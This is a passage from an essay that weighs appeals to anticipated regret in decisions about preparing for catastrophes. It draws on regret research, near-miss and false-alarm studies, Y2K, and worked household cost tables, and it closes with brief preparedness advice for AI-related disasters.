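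Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, repeated the bus-stop study with 2,600 visitors to a psychology museum in Chicago. Each visitor wrote a regretted action and a regretted inaction on a card and hung it on one of two pegs to show which was worse. Blue cards were for regrets from the last few days and red cards for regrets from the visitor's whole life. The action was worse for 58% of people with blue cards and 51% of people with red ones. Actions therefore troubled people slightly less over the longer period, but inactions never became the more common choice. The effect size was 0.065, below the 0.1 that researchers conventionally call small. Richardson and Gilovich suggest that many visitors were children or teenagers, who had not had long enough for the pattern to develop. This is plausible, but they did not record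 ages.

Some of the proposed causes would apply to a household caught unprepared. Gilovich and Medvec argue that the reasons for not acting fade with time. For example, current Cornell students thought an extra course would disrupt their lives more than graduates thought it would have disrupted theirs. Similarly, a household that chose not to keep supplies because they were a nuisance to store might later be unable to understand that reason.

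Another cause of regret over inaction fits this case less well. People can keep imagining benefits from something they never did, such as learning to dance, so the loss seems to grow. After a catastrophe, an unprepared household would know fairly precisely what it had lacked.

Even a reliable pattern wouldn't tell the household how large *R* is, because these studies mostly compare two regrets to find which is worse. Daniel Kahneman argued that long-term regrets about inaction are largely wistful and not very troubling. He and the original researchers then ran three joint studies of the emotions involved, and *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998) reports considerable common ground. Wistful regret about not taking dancing lessons is a poor guide to how a parent would feel about a hungry child.

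Only 10 of the 213 collected regrets concerned events outside the person's control, such as having polio as a child. This suggests that people seldom regret bad luck, even if they curse it. Any survivors of a catastrophe that preparation couldn't have softened would therefore probably feel little regret about failing to prepare, unless they wrongly believed that preparing would have helped.

Past experience can also change which mistake people regret more. Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, described two football coaches who both lost a match, one after changing his team and the other after leaving it alone. Readers who knew nothing about earlier matches expected the coach who made changes to feel more regret. Readers who were told that the previous match had also been a defeat expected more regret from the coach who did nothing.

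By analogy, a household that sat through a long blackout last winter and bought nothing afterwards would probably feel worse in a second one. Aiden Bowles had the opposite experience, because the hurricane warnings he had heard came to nothing. To someone with that history, leaving home yet again may seem to be the choice that needs justifying. However, the coaches were imaginary, and the readers were guessing how someone else would feel.

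### When expected regret changes behaviour

The largest body of evidence concerns health. *Anticipated Regret and Health Behavior* (Brewer, DeFrank and Gilkey, 2016) combined 81 studies with 45,618 participants, on subjects such as vaccination, cancer screening and dangerous driving. Anticipated regret had a correlation of 0.50 with intentions and 0.29 with actual behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation with behaviour corresponds to about 8% of the variation between people. An earlier review, *Anticipated regret as an additional predictor in the theory of planned behaviour* (Sandberg and Conner, 2008), found similar correlations of 0.47 and 0.28.

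People who expected to regret *not* acting were more likely to act, and those who expected to regret acting were less likely to. The correlations with behaviour were almost the same size, 0.29 and −0.28.

In studies that measured both, people's intentions had a correlation of 0.47 with anticipated regret but only 0.15 with how likely they thought the bad outcome was. This looks like premise 5 of the argument from regret in practice, since people seem to plan more around which mistake would feel worse than around which is more likely. However, the difference between the correlations wasn't reliable for what people actually did.

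Brewer and colleagues also found that in nine of the ten studies that measured both kinds of regret, people expected more regret from failing to vaccinate than from vaccinating. The average difference was very large, at more than one standard deviation. But all ten studies were about vaccination, which doctors recommend, and Brewer and colleagues think people expect less regret when they have followed accepted advice. By contrast, according to research that Howard describes, parents who are reluctant to vaccinate often expect to feel worse if the vaccine harms their child than if the disease does.

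If people regret skipping a precaution because accepted advice recommended it, the vaccination results may not apply to unusual precautions, and could even be reversed. Someone who stores six months of food has no doctor's advice supporting the decision, and their neighbours may find it funny.

Most of these studies only measured what people expected and what they did, so they can't show that one caused the other. *Interventions to Engage Affective Forecasting in Health-Related Decision Making* (Ellis, Elwyn and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence. It combined 38 studies in which researchers changed people's predictions about how a health choice would make them feel, and found small but consistent changes in behaviour. But in one attempt, described in *Encouraging COVID-19 vaccination by focusing on anticipated affect*, prompting people to anticipate regret had no significant effect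 on whether they intended to get vaccinated.

All this is evidence that expecting regret influences people, but it doesn't show whether they would feel that regret or should act on it. This influence could also lead the household to count some regret twice. If it reached its estimate of 50 for an unprepared catastrophe by picturing how dreadful it would feel to have bought nothing, the 50 already includes some of the regret that *R* would add.

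### What a later self knows

Regret could deserve attention even if it didn't hurt much. Howard gives the example of a car that 80% of buyers regret buying. This matters to anyone with similar tastes, but only because the buyers have presumably discovered some fault, such as poor safety or a rapid fall in value. A buyer who had already allowed for the fault would have no further reason to avoid the car. Similarly, if most generator owners regret buying one because the fuel goes stale, the household should add the cost of fresh fuel to its estimate and leave out the owners' regret.

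The argument from regret usually relies on a different advantage of hindsight, which is knowing whether the catastrophe came. Nobody has that knowledge beforehand, and deferring to what we will think once we have it can lead to bad decisions. Schroeder explains this with a case by the philosopher Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. Blocking the right shaft would save all ten, blocking the wrong one would drown them all, and blocking neither would leave one dead. Rescuers who can't tell where the miners are should block neither, even though they can be certain that they will later learn which shaft it was and think they should have blocked it.

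Partial preparation is similar. Suppose a small kit costs 0.4 and averts a harm of 20, while the full supplies cost 1 and avert 30. On the first estimate, the kit's expected loss is 7.6, compared with 7.8 for full preparation and 8.0 for none. But the kit is never the best choice in hindsight. If nothing happens, the household should have saved its money, and if a reducible catastrophe happens, it should have bought the full supplies. A household that rejected every option it was sure to fault later would therefore reject the kit, even though the kit has the lowest expected loss.

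Daniel Jacobson argues that regret is warranted only when someone has made a mistake. Howard disagrees and imagines selling a $5 lottery ticket for $20. The ticket has a 0.001% chance of winning a million dollars, so it is worth $10 on average, and the sale is a good one. Howard thinks the seller is still entitled to regret the sale if the ticket wins. If Howard is right, even reasonable regret may not be evidence of a bad decision. If Jacobson is right, the household can't know whether its regret would be warranted until it has worked out whether not preparing would be a mistake, which is the question it started with.

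### "I'll be glad I did it"

People reason from future gladness as well as from future regret. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) argues that this can go wrong even when the forecast is correct and the later feeling is reasonable. A teenage girl considering having a baby may know that, if she does, she will love the child and be glad she had it. It doesn't follow that she should have a baby now. Her gladness will come from her attachment to a particular child, who wouldn't exist if she had waited. It is reasonable for her to be glad that this child exists, even if waiting would have been better for her and for the child she would have had later.

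Schroeder argues that someone who decided only by avoiding regret would have as many children as possible. Parents rarely regret having a child, while people without children sometimes regret having none. The same is true of each additional child.

Most preparations don't create attachments of this kind. Someone who stores tinned food can still wish they had spent the money on something else. But a family that moves away from a military target may make friends in the new town, and a child may meet her future husband there. They will then be glad they moved even if the danger was negligible, though if they had stayed, they might have been just as glad of that. If Paloma O'Riley valued the people she met through her Y2K preparedness groups, that would be a good reason for her to be pleased with how things went, but not evidence that the computers had been likely to fail.

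### Regret as a sign of changing values

Philosophers call an experience *transformative* if it changes what people care about and no one can fully imagine it beforehand. Howard discusses patients with recurrent lymphoma who undergo a transplant with very intensive chemotherapy. They tend to feel that they have no choice, because they see the alternative as death. After the treatment, a significant number say that they wouldn't consent to it again. Most had been through chemotherapy before, but it hadn't prepared them for how bad this would be.

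Howard doesn't think these patients necessarily made a mistake. Only the treatment could give them the information they lacked, and it changed their priorities. A new patient has no simple way to use their regret. She can't compare how intensely she would regret each option, because she doesn't know what either would be like. Counting how many earlier patients regretted the treatment is more reliable, but Howard worries that it is impersonal, since a doctor or judge could do the same count and decide for her. Howard prefers a more modest use, in which hearing about their regret can make the patient notice that she doesn't know how bad the pain would be or what she would come to value. She can then reconsider alternatives she had dismissed, such as palliative care.

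A long breakdown of food and power supplies could well be transformative, and the household's figure of 50 for the loss if unprepared is a guess by people who have never gone hungry for a month. Suppose survivors of a siege convinced the household that the loss would be 80 if it were unprepared and still 20 if it were prepared. Preparing would then avert a harm of 60 instead of 30, the threshold would fall to about 1.7%, and the household should prepare even on its second estimate. Once the household has used the survivors' regret to correct the table, it need not give that regret any further weight. Survivors' reports could also weaken the case for preparing. People who had sheltered successfully might report that life afterwards was much worse than they had expected, and the household would then have to raise the 20.

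Howard suspects that people's regrets are more trustworthy than their satisfaction, because people adapt to almost anything and have ways of avoiding blame. If many of them still express regret, something was probably wrong. This sounds plausible, but Howard notes that psychologists have not studied this much.

### The story of one's life

Schroeder's own defence of regret is about major decisions. In one of his examples, Dwight has spent eight years building a small company, and a large competitor offers to buy it, double everyone's salary and scrap its product. Dwight suspects he would be quite happy after selling. But he thinks that if things went badly he would always regret it, whereas he can't imagine regretting a decision to carry on, so he turns the offer down.

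In another example, Crystal is choosing where to train as a cardiologist, and a famous hospital is only her third choice. Under the matching system, doctors learn whether they could have got into places they ranked above their match, but not places they ranked below it. If Crystal ranked the famous hospital third and was unhappy elsewhere, she would always wonder about it. So she ranks it first and hopes it rejects her. Her regret depends on what she would know and what she would keep thinking about, but the regret measure includes neither.

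Schroeder explains these choices by the stories people tell about their own lives. A few decisions will be important in any such story, and people can often tell in advance which ones. *Narrative regret* is his term for being unable to accept oneself as the author of the story, and it can leave a person stuck. If Dwight wants a life he can accept as his own work, it makes sense for him to ask which choice would make this difficult when the decision is an important one, but he doesn't need to ask when he is choosing a brand of soap.

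Storing a few weeks' food usually matters as little to someone's life story as buying soap, but it could become the central fact of that life if the catastrophe came. Larger preparations will matter to the story whatever happens. Someone who gave up a career to build a desert retreat would have to explain that decision to himself for decades, as would someone who never started a career because he expected the world to end. Narrative regret therefore seems to be a reason for caution about both choices. This reason applies even if no disaster comes, so it may deserve more attention from would-be survivalists than the usual worry about being caught unprepared.

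Schroeder claims only that this way of deciding makes sense, and he admits that it can fail. People are good at revising their stories, so a person may avoid regret later only by telling a story they would now reject. He adds that someone who has children purely for fear of regretting childlessness can't really be the author of that choice, because the fear has taken over the story. The same could happen to someone who arranged his whole life around a possible disaster for fear of regretting that he had ignored it.

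### Defending the choice from every branch

In *Hypothetical Retrospection*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2007) uses imagined hindsight to help people make choices that they could later defend as morally acceptable, given what they knew when they chose. He isn't trying to prevent regret, which is often unavoidable because it may depend on facts that nobody had at the time. One of his examples is a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a building that is only used for a short time. No fire breaks out, but the owner can still maintain that installing the alarm was right, because there could have been a fire and the alarm would have saved lives.

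To use the method, the household lists each way each choice could turn out, which Hansson calls a branch. It then imagines being at the end of each branch and having to justify what it did.

| Choice | What happened | What the household has to defend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prepare | No catastrophe | Spending 1 on supplies it never used |
| Prepare | Reducible catastrophe | Spending 1, which saved it 30 |
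| Prepare | Unpreventable catastrophe | Spending 1 on supplies that were useless |
| Do not prepare | No catastrophe | Having taken a risk that did not materialise |
| Do not prepare | Reducible catastrophe | Losing 50 when it could have lost 21 |
| Do not prepare | Unpreventable catastrophe | Having taken a risk that made no difference |

The household may defend its decision using only its original probabilities. On the first estimate, the supplies were worth 1.2 on average and cost 1. A household that prepared can therefore justify its decision in all three branches, including the two where the supplies were no use. In the reducible catastrophe, a household that did not prepare would have to tell its hungry children that it had gone without supplies that were worth buying by its own figures. It could say that the decision was close, but preparing still passes the test more easily.

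On the second estimate, the supplies were worth only 0.6 but cost 1. A household that did not prepare can truthfully give this as its reason, even to the hungry children. The reason may not console them, but it remains true after the catastrophe. It would be even stronger if the chance were one in a million. Unlike minimax regret, Hansson's method can therefore allow a household to ignore a remote danger.

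A household that prepares anyway at 2% pays 0.4 more than the supplies are worth on average, which is a mistake by the standard of expected value. But if it spends its own money because it wants to be on the safe side, it seems to do nothing morally unacceptable. Preparing and not preparing would then both be morally acceptable. This would be different if the money had been meant for a grandmother's medicine.

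Another advantage of the method is that it works even for the third branch of each choice, where an unpreventable catastrophe may leave no one to look back. We only imagine looking back, so the method doesn't require a survivor.

The household has the same information in every branch, so its defence should be equally good in all of them, and in principle it could judge the choice once, at the beginning. Imagining each branch separately helps because people overlook things when they think about averages. Picturing the reducible catastrophe may remind the parents that their children had no say, or that an elderly neighbour was counting on them. When they picture the quiet branch, they may remember who went without something to pay for the supplies.

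It is harder to say what makes a defence good enough. If a defence succeeds whenever the choice had the better expected value, the method only repeats the earlier expected-value calculation. If parents must always keep some food for their children when they can afford it, preparing may be required even at a probability of 2%, but that requirement comes from the rule about children. Hansson leaves such standards to ordinary moral judgement. When no option is fully defensible in every branch, he would choose the option whose worst failing is least serious. This resembles maximin, but it ranks options by how badly people acted rather than how much they lost.

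### Regret and self-blame

Hansson's test works only if people can distinguish wishing they had chosen otherwise, because another choice would have turned out better, from blaming themselves for having chosen badly. Robert Sugden, one of the founders of regret theory, separated these two feelings in *Regret, Recrimination and Rationality* (1985). Howard's lottery seller has good reason to wish for a different choice but no reason for self-blame. Howard also describes a father who bets his child's college fund at a casino and wins four times the money. The father deserves blame, but it would be odd for him to wish he hadn't made the bet.

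The same thing can happen to the household. If it carefully estimates the reducible risk at 2% and doesn't prepare, and the catastrophe then happens, it has a large regret but nothing to blame itself for. A household that ignores a 20% risk is reckless, but by this measure it has no regret if nothing happens.

This distinction makes it harder to count regret as a harm. If *R* consists mostly of self-blame, its size depends on whether not preparing was justified, which is what the household is trying to find out. The household can't settle this by assuming it would blame itself, because if it had good reasons for going without supplies, it should feel much less self-blame. Some people would blame themselves anyway, as Halle B. did after surviving Hurricane Ian. A household that knows it would react this way can reasonably include the pain it expects in its sum.

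## Correcting for what the record leaves out

People predict regret by recalling earlier decisions, their own and other people's. Most of these memories are of dangers that never materialized, and hardly any include what would have happened under the other choice. A household that relies on them will probably overestimate how much it would regret preparing and underestimate how much it would regret not preparing.

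### Disasters that never happen

When a precaution prevents a disaster, people afterwards see a costly effort and no disaster, just as they would after a false alarm. This is the *preparedness paradox*, in which a precaution looks less necessary the better it works. Nobody at the Oak Ridge plant saw the explosion that Feynman's advice may have prevented. One of Horn's readers remarked that early action seems useful only when it only partly succeeds, because people can then see some of the disaster. Day and Dennis, a marketing professor and a management consultant, use almost the same name for a different problem, which is that leaders often ignore a credible warning if they can't tell when the danger will arrive.

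The paradox would probably persist even if people could see what their precautions had saved them. Meyer (2012), in *Failing to Learn from Experience about Catastrophes*, describes an experiment that suggests this. In a computer game, 203 students and university staff each owned a house worth 50,000 in an imaginary country and went through three hurricane seasons, with 10 to 14 storms in each. As a storm approached, they could buy partial protection cheaply or complete protection for 2,500. After every storm, the screen showed the damage they had suffered and the damage they would have suffered without protection.

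Players bought more protection after a storm that had cost them a lot. The damage they had avoided had no detectable effect on what they bought next, although they had just seen the amount. After a storm that caused them no losses, they cut back by as much when their protection had worked as when the storm had missed them. When complete protection was the best choice, they bought it only 33% of the time in the first season and 50% in the third. Even in the third season, their storm losses were nearly three times what they would have been under the best policy.

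This was a game for small prizes, and only 8% of the players had ever been in a hurricane, so real homeowners may do better. But the game showed players the damage they had escaped, which real homeowners seldom see.

### Learning to wait

Most people who wait out a warning come to no harm, and Horn's main worry is that this gradually teaches them to wait. Meyer shows how it could happen with a simple model of a homeowner who decides every year whether to fit storm shutters. Her probability of fitting them in year *t* is

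*P*ₜ = *αP*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *α*)*x*ₜ₋₁,

where *α* measures how slowly her habits change and *x* is the encouragement she got from the previous year. A storm gives an *x* of 1. A quiet year gives a smaller number, which depends on how vividly she imagines the storm that might have come.

In Meyer's example, *α* is 0.6, the chance of a storm is 20% a year and *x* is 0.2 after a quiet year. If her probability of fitting shutters is 30%, a storm raises it to 58%. It then falls to 43% after one quiet year and 34% after two. In the long run, she fits them about 36% of the time, even though they are worth the money every year. She would learn to fit them every year only if imagined losses affected her as much as real ones.

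Insurance sales have followed a similar course. Meyer reports that Americans took out 53% more new flood policies in the year after Hurricane Katrina, but by 2008 new purchases had returned to their earlier level and holders had cancelled a third of existing policies. He warns that this doesn't prove people forgot, because they may have bought too much insurance out of fright and then sensibly corrected the mistake.

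A reader of Horn's essay similarly objected that many false alarms had rightly taught them to wait, because each one was evidence that the signal was noisy, and the best possible error rate isn't zero. Horn agreed that the downsides of acting and the frequency of false alarms both matter. But he worried that people go from believing that signals are noisy to believing that waiting is usually safe, and end up demanding more certainty than they would if they did the calculation.

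The household can apply its earlier threshold to warnings. If responding to a warning costs as much and averts as much harm as the household's supplies do, the household should respond as long as at least one warning in 30 is genuine. Horn reports that about three in four American tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado in the warned area. About one in four is therefore genuine, which is far more than this household would need.

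Suppose the household doesn't know how reliable the warnings are, and thinks it equally likely that 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 is genuine. The chance that the first warning is genuine is 5.5%, so the household should act. After ten false alarms, the chance that the next warning is genuine would be 3.5%, still just above the 3.3% threshold. After twelve, it would be 3.2%, and the household should start ignoring the warnings.

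Each false alarm should count as evidence, but only a little, and a household's own run of them is weaker evidence than it feels. Even if 1 warning in 10 were genuine, about 35% of households would find that their first ten warnings were all false, and most of these households would by then feel quite sure that waiting was wise.

False alarms don't always make people ignore the next warning. In 1996 some South Carolinians evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran threatened them later that year. Dillon recounts in *Close encounters* that the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect and did not find one. The needless evacuation had only a minor influence on people's decisions about Fran. Aiden Bowles may have experienced a much longer run of false alarms than they had.

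### Near misses

A *near miss* is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. It should be more alarming than an uneventful year. According to AIHA, an American association for workplace health and safety, most people see a near miss as a false alarm until something bad happens, and safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely see it as a warning beforehand.

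Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. Louis Slotin might likewise have been rated highly for every experiment in which his screwdriver did not slip.

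In further studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, so the riskier choice may not be defensible as learning, even though each escape is some evidence that escapes are common. A household could likewise keep 4% in its table while coming to dread the catastrophe less. Its threshold calculation would stay the same, but it would forecast less regret, because it bases that forecast on how dreadful the catastrophe seems.

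Expertise does little to stop people from preparing less after a near miss. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters. Newswise reports that after a near miss, people in both groups chose less flood insurance, and sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate from a hurricane.

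The effect can be small, though. Meyer found that players bought slightly less protection after a storm had missed them, but only when the storm was in the strongest category (*p* = 0.03). The effect also depends on how people interpret the near miss. Dillon distinguishes a "resilient" near miss, which people take as a sign that they can cope, from a "vulnerable" one, which they see as a disaster that almost happened. People who see a near miss as vulnerable are more likely to take precautions next time. A hurricane that weakens just before landfall can be either, depending on whether people remember the undamaged houses or the forecast.

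### Results that nobody learns

Felt regret also depends on what people find out. In *Ignorance is bliss*, Cerrone, Feri and Neary (2023) assume that people can regret turning down an option only if they learn how it would have turned out. Suppose a safe choice is worth 1, and a gamble pays a prize half the time and otherwise pays nothing. Someone who will learn the gamble's result either way should take it if the prize is worth at least 2. But suppose she will learn the result only if she gambles, and she minds each unit of regret half as much as a unit of loss. In their model, she should then gamble only if the prize is worth at least 2.5, because the safe choice now keeps her from learning what the gamble would have paid.

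In an online experiment, most participants chose a certain £3.50 over a 20% chance of £10. Of the 757 who took the money and reached the next stage, 110 (14.5%) copied out a tedious 20-character password to avoid learning whether they would have won. Those 110 were then paired with partners, and could stay ignorant only if their partner also chose not to know. Nearly all who expected their partner to stay ignorant chose the same, but 43% of those who expected their partner to look decided to look too.

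A household without supplies might likewise feel little regret after a catastrophe if nobody on its street had any, since it could tell itself that supplies would have made no difference. This would be harder to believe if the family next door had stored food and was eating well. A household that did prepare can't avoid regret this way after a quiet year, because it can see the unopened tins in its own cupboard. The measured regrets are still 29 for being unprepared in a catastrophe and 1 for preparing needlessly, but the household may expect to feel a much smaller share of the first than of the second.

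This mechanism has limits. More than five in six participants at that stage wanted to know what they had missed, and Cerrone and colleagues concede that people often say they regret a choice even when they can never know how the alternative would have gone. Still, a household that expects little regret should consider whether this is because it has chosen well or only because it expects never to find out.

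### When nobody is left to look back

In the cases so far, survivors could in principle collect the missing evidence, but extinction would leave no one to collect it. In *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), Grace Kind imagines two civilisations that face the same danger from asteroids. Civilisation A pays for detection and deflection, stops the asteroids that come and concludes that its strategy works. Civilisation B does nothing, and if no asteroid hits it, it also concludes that its strategy works. If one does hit, Civilisation B is destroyed before it can learn that its strategy failed.

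To see how strong the effect could be, suppose there are 1,000 civilisations of each type, and each faces a 10% chance of a fatal impact every century. After twenty centuries, all the As survive, but only about 120 of the Bs do. Each of those 120 has a perfect safety record and has saved a lot of money. Kind concludes that people should be very sceptical of neglecting existential risks, because neglect looks more successful to the survivors than it is.

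Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a related problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Scientists estimate the risk of asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes from how often they have happened, but nobody can find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing. Suppose a past catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening, and observers would later appear in only 10% of the histories where it happened. Out of 100 possible histories, 50 would contain observers and no catastrophe, 5 would contain both, and 45 would contain the catastrophe and no observers. Observers would find the catastrophe in only 5 of their 55 histories, so they might conclude that its chance was about 9% when it was really 50%.

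Some critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), deny that the record is biased in this way. One version of the objection treats the observers' existence as part of the evidence. Suppose the catastrophe would always prevent observers from existing, and its chance was either 10% or 50%. An observer who takes her own existence for granted learns nothing about the risk from a past without the catastrophe, since she could not have seen any other kind. But the chance that she would exist and see such a past was 90% in the first case and only 50% in the second. If she counts both facts, they favour the lower risk, just as an ordinary safety record would. John Leslie's example of a firing squad illustrates this. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect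 that they meant to miss.

Philosophers disagree about when one's own existence should count as evidence, and no experiment will settle the matter. The objection seems strong against the claim that a clean record means nothing, but it is weaker against Kind's point. The surviving Bs may reasonably think the danger somewhat smaller than they would have before, but their survival gives them no reason to think that neglect is a better strategy than A's.

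Extinction also matters because it would leave no one to feel regret. In the household's second estimate, the reducible risk is 2%. If this catastrophe would kill everyone who might later regret the failure to prepare, the losses in the table stay the same, because the loss of 50 already includes the harm of dying. Regret theory earlier reversed the expected-value advice by counting the regret of 29 as about 156. If that extra weight is justified by how painful a large regret is, there is no reason to apply it when nobody will feel any.

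| | Case for preparing | Case against | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret theory, with survivors | 0.02 × 156 = 3.1 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 | Prepare |
| Regret theory, no survivors | 0.02 × 29 = 0.58 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 | Do not prepare |
| Minimax regret, either way | 29 | 1 | Prepare |

Without survivors, regret theory gives the same answer as expected value. Minimax regret still favours preparing, because it uses regret as a measure that doesn't depend on anyone feeling it. The appeal to future feelings is therefore weakest for the catastrophes that people usually have in mind when they make it. "You would never forgive yourself" doesn't apply to a sudden end of the world, because nobody would be left to feel regret. The appeal keeps some force in other cases, since a family that starves over several weeks has time to feel regret, and relatives elsewhere may live to feel it.

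### What happened in 2000

Most of these problems appear in the case of Y2K. By estimates made at the time, governments and companies worldwide spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing date fields. When the date changed, shops printed misdated receipts, some ticketing and monitoring systems failed, and a few nuclear plants and satellite systems had trouble, but power, banking and telephones kept working.

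Some of the failures were serious for the people they affected. In Sheffield, England, hospital software miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months afterwards, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. This shows that the fault could do harm where nobody had fixed it, but not how much harm the repairs prevented elsewhere.

The best argument that people overreacted comes from countries that prepared much less. Italy, Russia and South Korea are the usual examples, and none of them suffered the collapse that many had predicted. Many schools and small businesses in the United States also made few repairs and had little trouble. If the danger had been as great as the warnings implied, all of these should have fared visibly worse.

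Countries that spent little on Y2K repairs are hard to compare with those that spent heavily. Some depended less on computers, so the same fault could do less damage there. Many also used software that American and other foreign suppliers had already corrected, so they benefited from repairs they hadn't paid for. Others made late repairs that estimates of their spending may have missed. And a small office that found a wrong date in January could often correct it by hand, while a bank with millions of accounts might not have been able to.

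The question of whether the effort was needed also covers several decisions. Repairing the main systems of a bank or power company was probably worth the money, given what a long failure would have cost, but checking every minor device may not have been. Nobody can tell from the total bill and the quiet New Year where the useful spending stopped, and the experience of the less-prepared countries suggests only that some of it was unnecessary.

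Private preparers made yet another kind of decision. In early 1999, about one American in five had considered stockpiling food and water. Most of them risked little, because they could eat the food later. Scott Olmsted risked much more with his desert retreat, but hardened survivalists thought he had done too little and was too close to Los Angeles. Paloma O'Riley not only turned down the contract but also gave up much of her time to local meetings and to lobbying state officials.

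The smooth rollover to 2000 doesn't prove that people who prepared for the Y2K bug were wrong. A household in 1998 had no way to test the professional repairs, and experts disagreed about whether they would be finished in time. Even if the repairs prevented a disaster and made private supplies unnecessary, that wouldn't make it foolish to have bought them. But the bug being real doesn't justify a desert retreat, because the value of a retreat depended on how likely the repairs were to fail badly enough for people to need one.

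People who remember Y2K as a hoax and people who remember it as a triumph of engineering may have learned the same thing from it. Horn points out that both groups can recall doing nothing themselves and being fine.

### Checking the record

People deciding whether to prepare can recover some of the missing evidence by comparing those who prepared with those who didn't. After the earthquake and tsunami of 2011 interrupted its supplies, Toyota required its suppliers to stock enough computer chips for up to six months of production. Day and Dennis report that during the chip shortage in the first half of 2021, Toyota ran at 92% of capacity, while Ford and General Motors ran at 60%. The companies differed in other ways, so the stock of chips may not explain the whole gap. But all three faced the same shortage and did not share chips, which makes the comparison cleaner than the one between countries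 in 2000. Gunnison's escape from influenza is harder to interpret, because the town was small and isolated and also took precautions.

Counting near misses as well as disasters is another useful check. Tinsley notes that organisations could use near misses to prevent later disasters but often don't, sometimes because of bad leadership and sometimes for more basic psychological reasons. For each near miss, the decider should ask whether a safeguard or luck prevented a disaster, and roughly how likely a worse outcome was. Twenty near misses that each had a 5% chance of becoming a disaster amount to one expected disaster, even if none occurred. These percentages will be guesses, but someone who counts only disasters is in effect assuming they were all zero.

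The decider should also write down warnings before anyone knows how they will turn out. In 2015, Dennis and his colleagues warned New Zealand businesses that a pandemic could disrupt their supply chains, and neither the companies nor the government made noticeable changes. Their public report shows that they saw the danger before Covid-19. But people remember this warning because it came true. To learn how much attention such reports deserve, a company would need a list of all the warnings it received in 2015, including those that did not come true.

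Day and Dennis recommend that leadership teams review their past "hits and misses", but caution that these reviews are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Notes made at the time help correct for this bias. The household could record the date of each warning, the probability it gave to the danger, what it did, and what it expected to regret. After a year without a disaster, it should also note whether the danger never arose, somebody prevented it, or the household was lucky, and leave the entry open if it can't tell.

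## Choosing how much to prepare, and when: the case of AI

A household that writes down its warnings can also decide in advance what it will do about the next one. This makes the decision easier, because the household can buy some things now, leave others until the danger looks greater, and rule a few out, rather than choosing between buying everything now and never buying anything.

### How much to buy

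In the earlier example, a small kit cost 0.4 and averted a harm of 20 in a reducible catastrophe, while the full supplies cost 1 and averted 30. Suppose the household splits the small kit into two purchases and also considers a desert retreat like Scott Olmsted's. The table shows what each step adds to the ones before it.

| Step | Extra cost | Extra harm averted | Reducible risk needed to justify it |
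| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water and torches | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| Rest of the small kit | 0.3 | 10 | 3% |
| Rest of the full supplies | 0.6 | 10 | 6% |
| Desert retreat | 9 | 15 | 60% |

The last column is the extra cost divided by the extra harm averted. On the first estimate, with a reducible risk of 4%, the household should buy only the small kit, because the rest of the full supplies would cost 0.6 and be worth 0.4 on average. The full supplies passed the earlier test, at 3.3%, because the cheap items in the package made up for the expensive ones.

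On the second estimate, which puts the reducible risk at 2%, the household should buy only the water and torches. The two estimates led to opposite advice when the choice was all or nothing, but now they lead to spending 0.4 or 0.1, so a household that can't decide between them has much less at stake.

Minimax regret also gives a stopping point, but a later one: the household should buy the full supplies and skip the retreat, whatever the probability. Its largest possible regret is then 6, which occurs if there is a reducible catastrophe and it has no retreat. The largest possible regret is 10 with the retreat, if the 10 is wasted, and about 15 with only the small kit.

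### When to buy

Some of these purchases can wait for a warning. Suppose half of all reducible catastrophes come with a warning early enough to act on, and there is a 3% chance of a false alarm. On the first estimate, there is a genuine warning in 2 cases out of 100, a false alarm in 3, and a reducible catastrophe without warning in 2. The table shows the average benefit of each step after subtracting its cost.

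| Step | Buy now | Wait for a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water and torches | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Rest of the small kit | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rest of the full supplies | −0.20 | 0.17 |
| Desert retreat | −8.40 | −0.15 |

The rest of the full supplies are worth buying after a warning but not today. By waiting for a warning, the household pays the 0.6 in only 5 cases out of 100 and still averts a harm of 10 in 2 of them. The retreat isn't worth buying even after a warning, because the reducible risk rises only to 2 in 5, or 40%, and it would have to reach 60% to justify the purchase.

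The right-hand column assumes that the shops still have everything after the warning. If there were only an even chance of that, waiting to buy the rest of the small kit would be worth about 0.09, and the household should buy it now. Slow steps have a similar problem, since a desert retreat can't be built in the week before a disaster.

Waiting also requires the household to recognise the warning when it comes. Horn worried that people who have sat through false alarms keep asking for more certainty, and a frightened household might make the opposite mistake and buy the retreat. It can guard against both mistakes by writing down a *trigger*, an event that anyone could check, and what it will do if that event happens. For example, it could write, "If the government closes schools because of a new disease, we buy another month's food that day." A trigger such as "if things get serious" is too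 vague, because the household would have to decide what counts as serious when it is least able to think clearly.

### Advice for households

Norman's advice about AI disasters stays close to the top of the first table. He recommends steps that are cheap, useful in many situations and don't require predicting exactly what will happen. One is a reusable respirator, which costs roughly £20 to £40 with filters. He would buy it now because supplies could run out quickly in a severe pandemic, and because a mask helps only if it fits and its owner has practised using it. He also suggests keeping enough food, water and medicine for a week or two.

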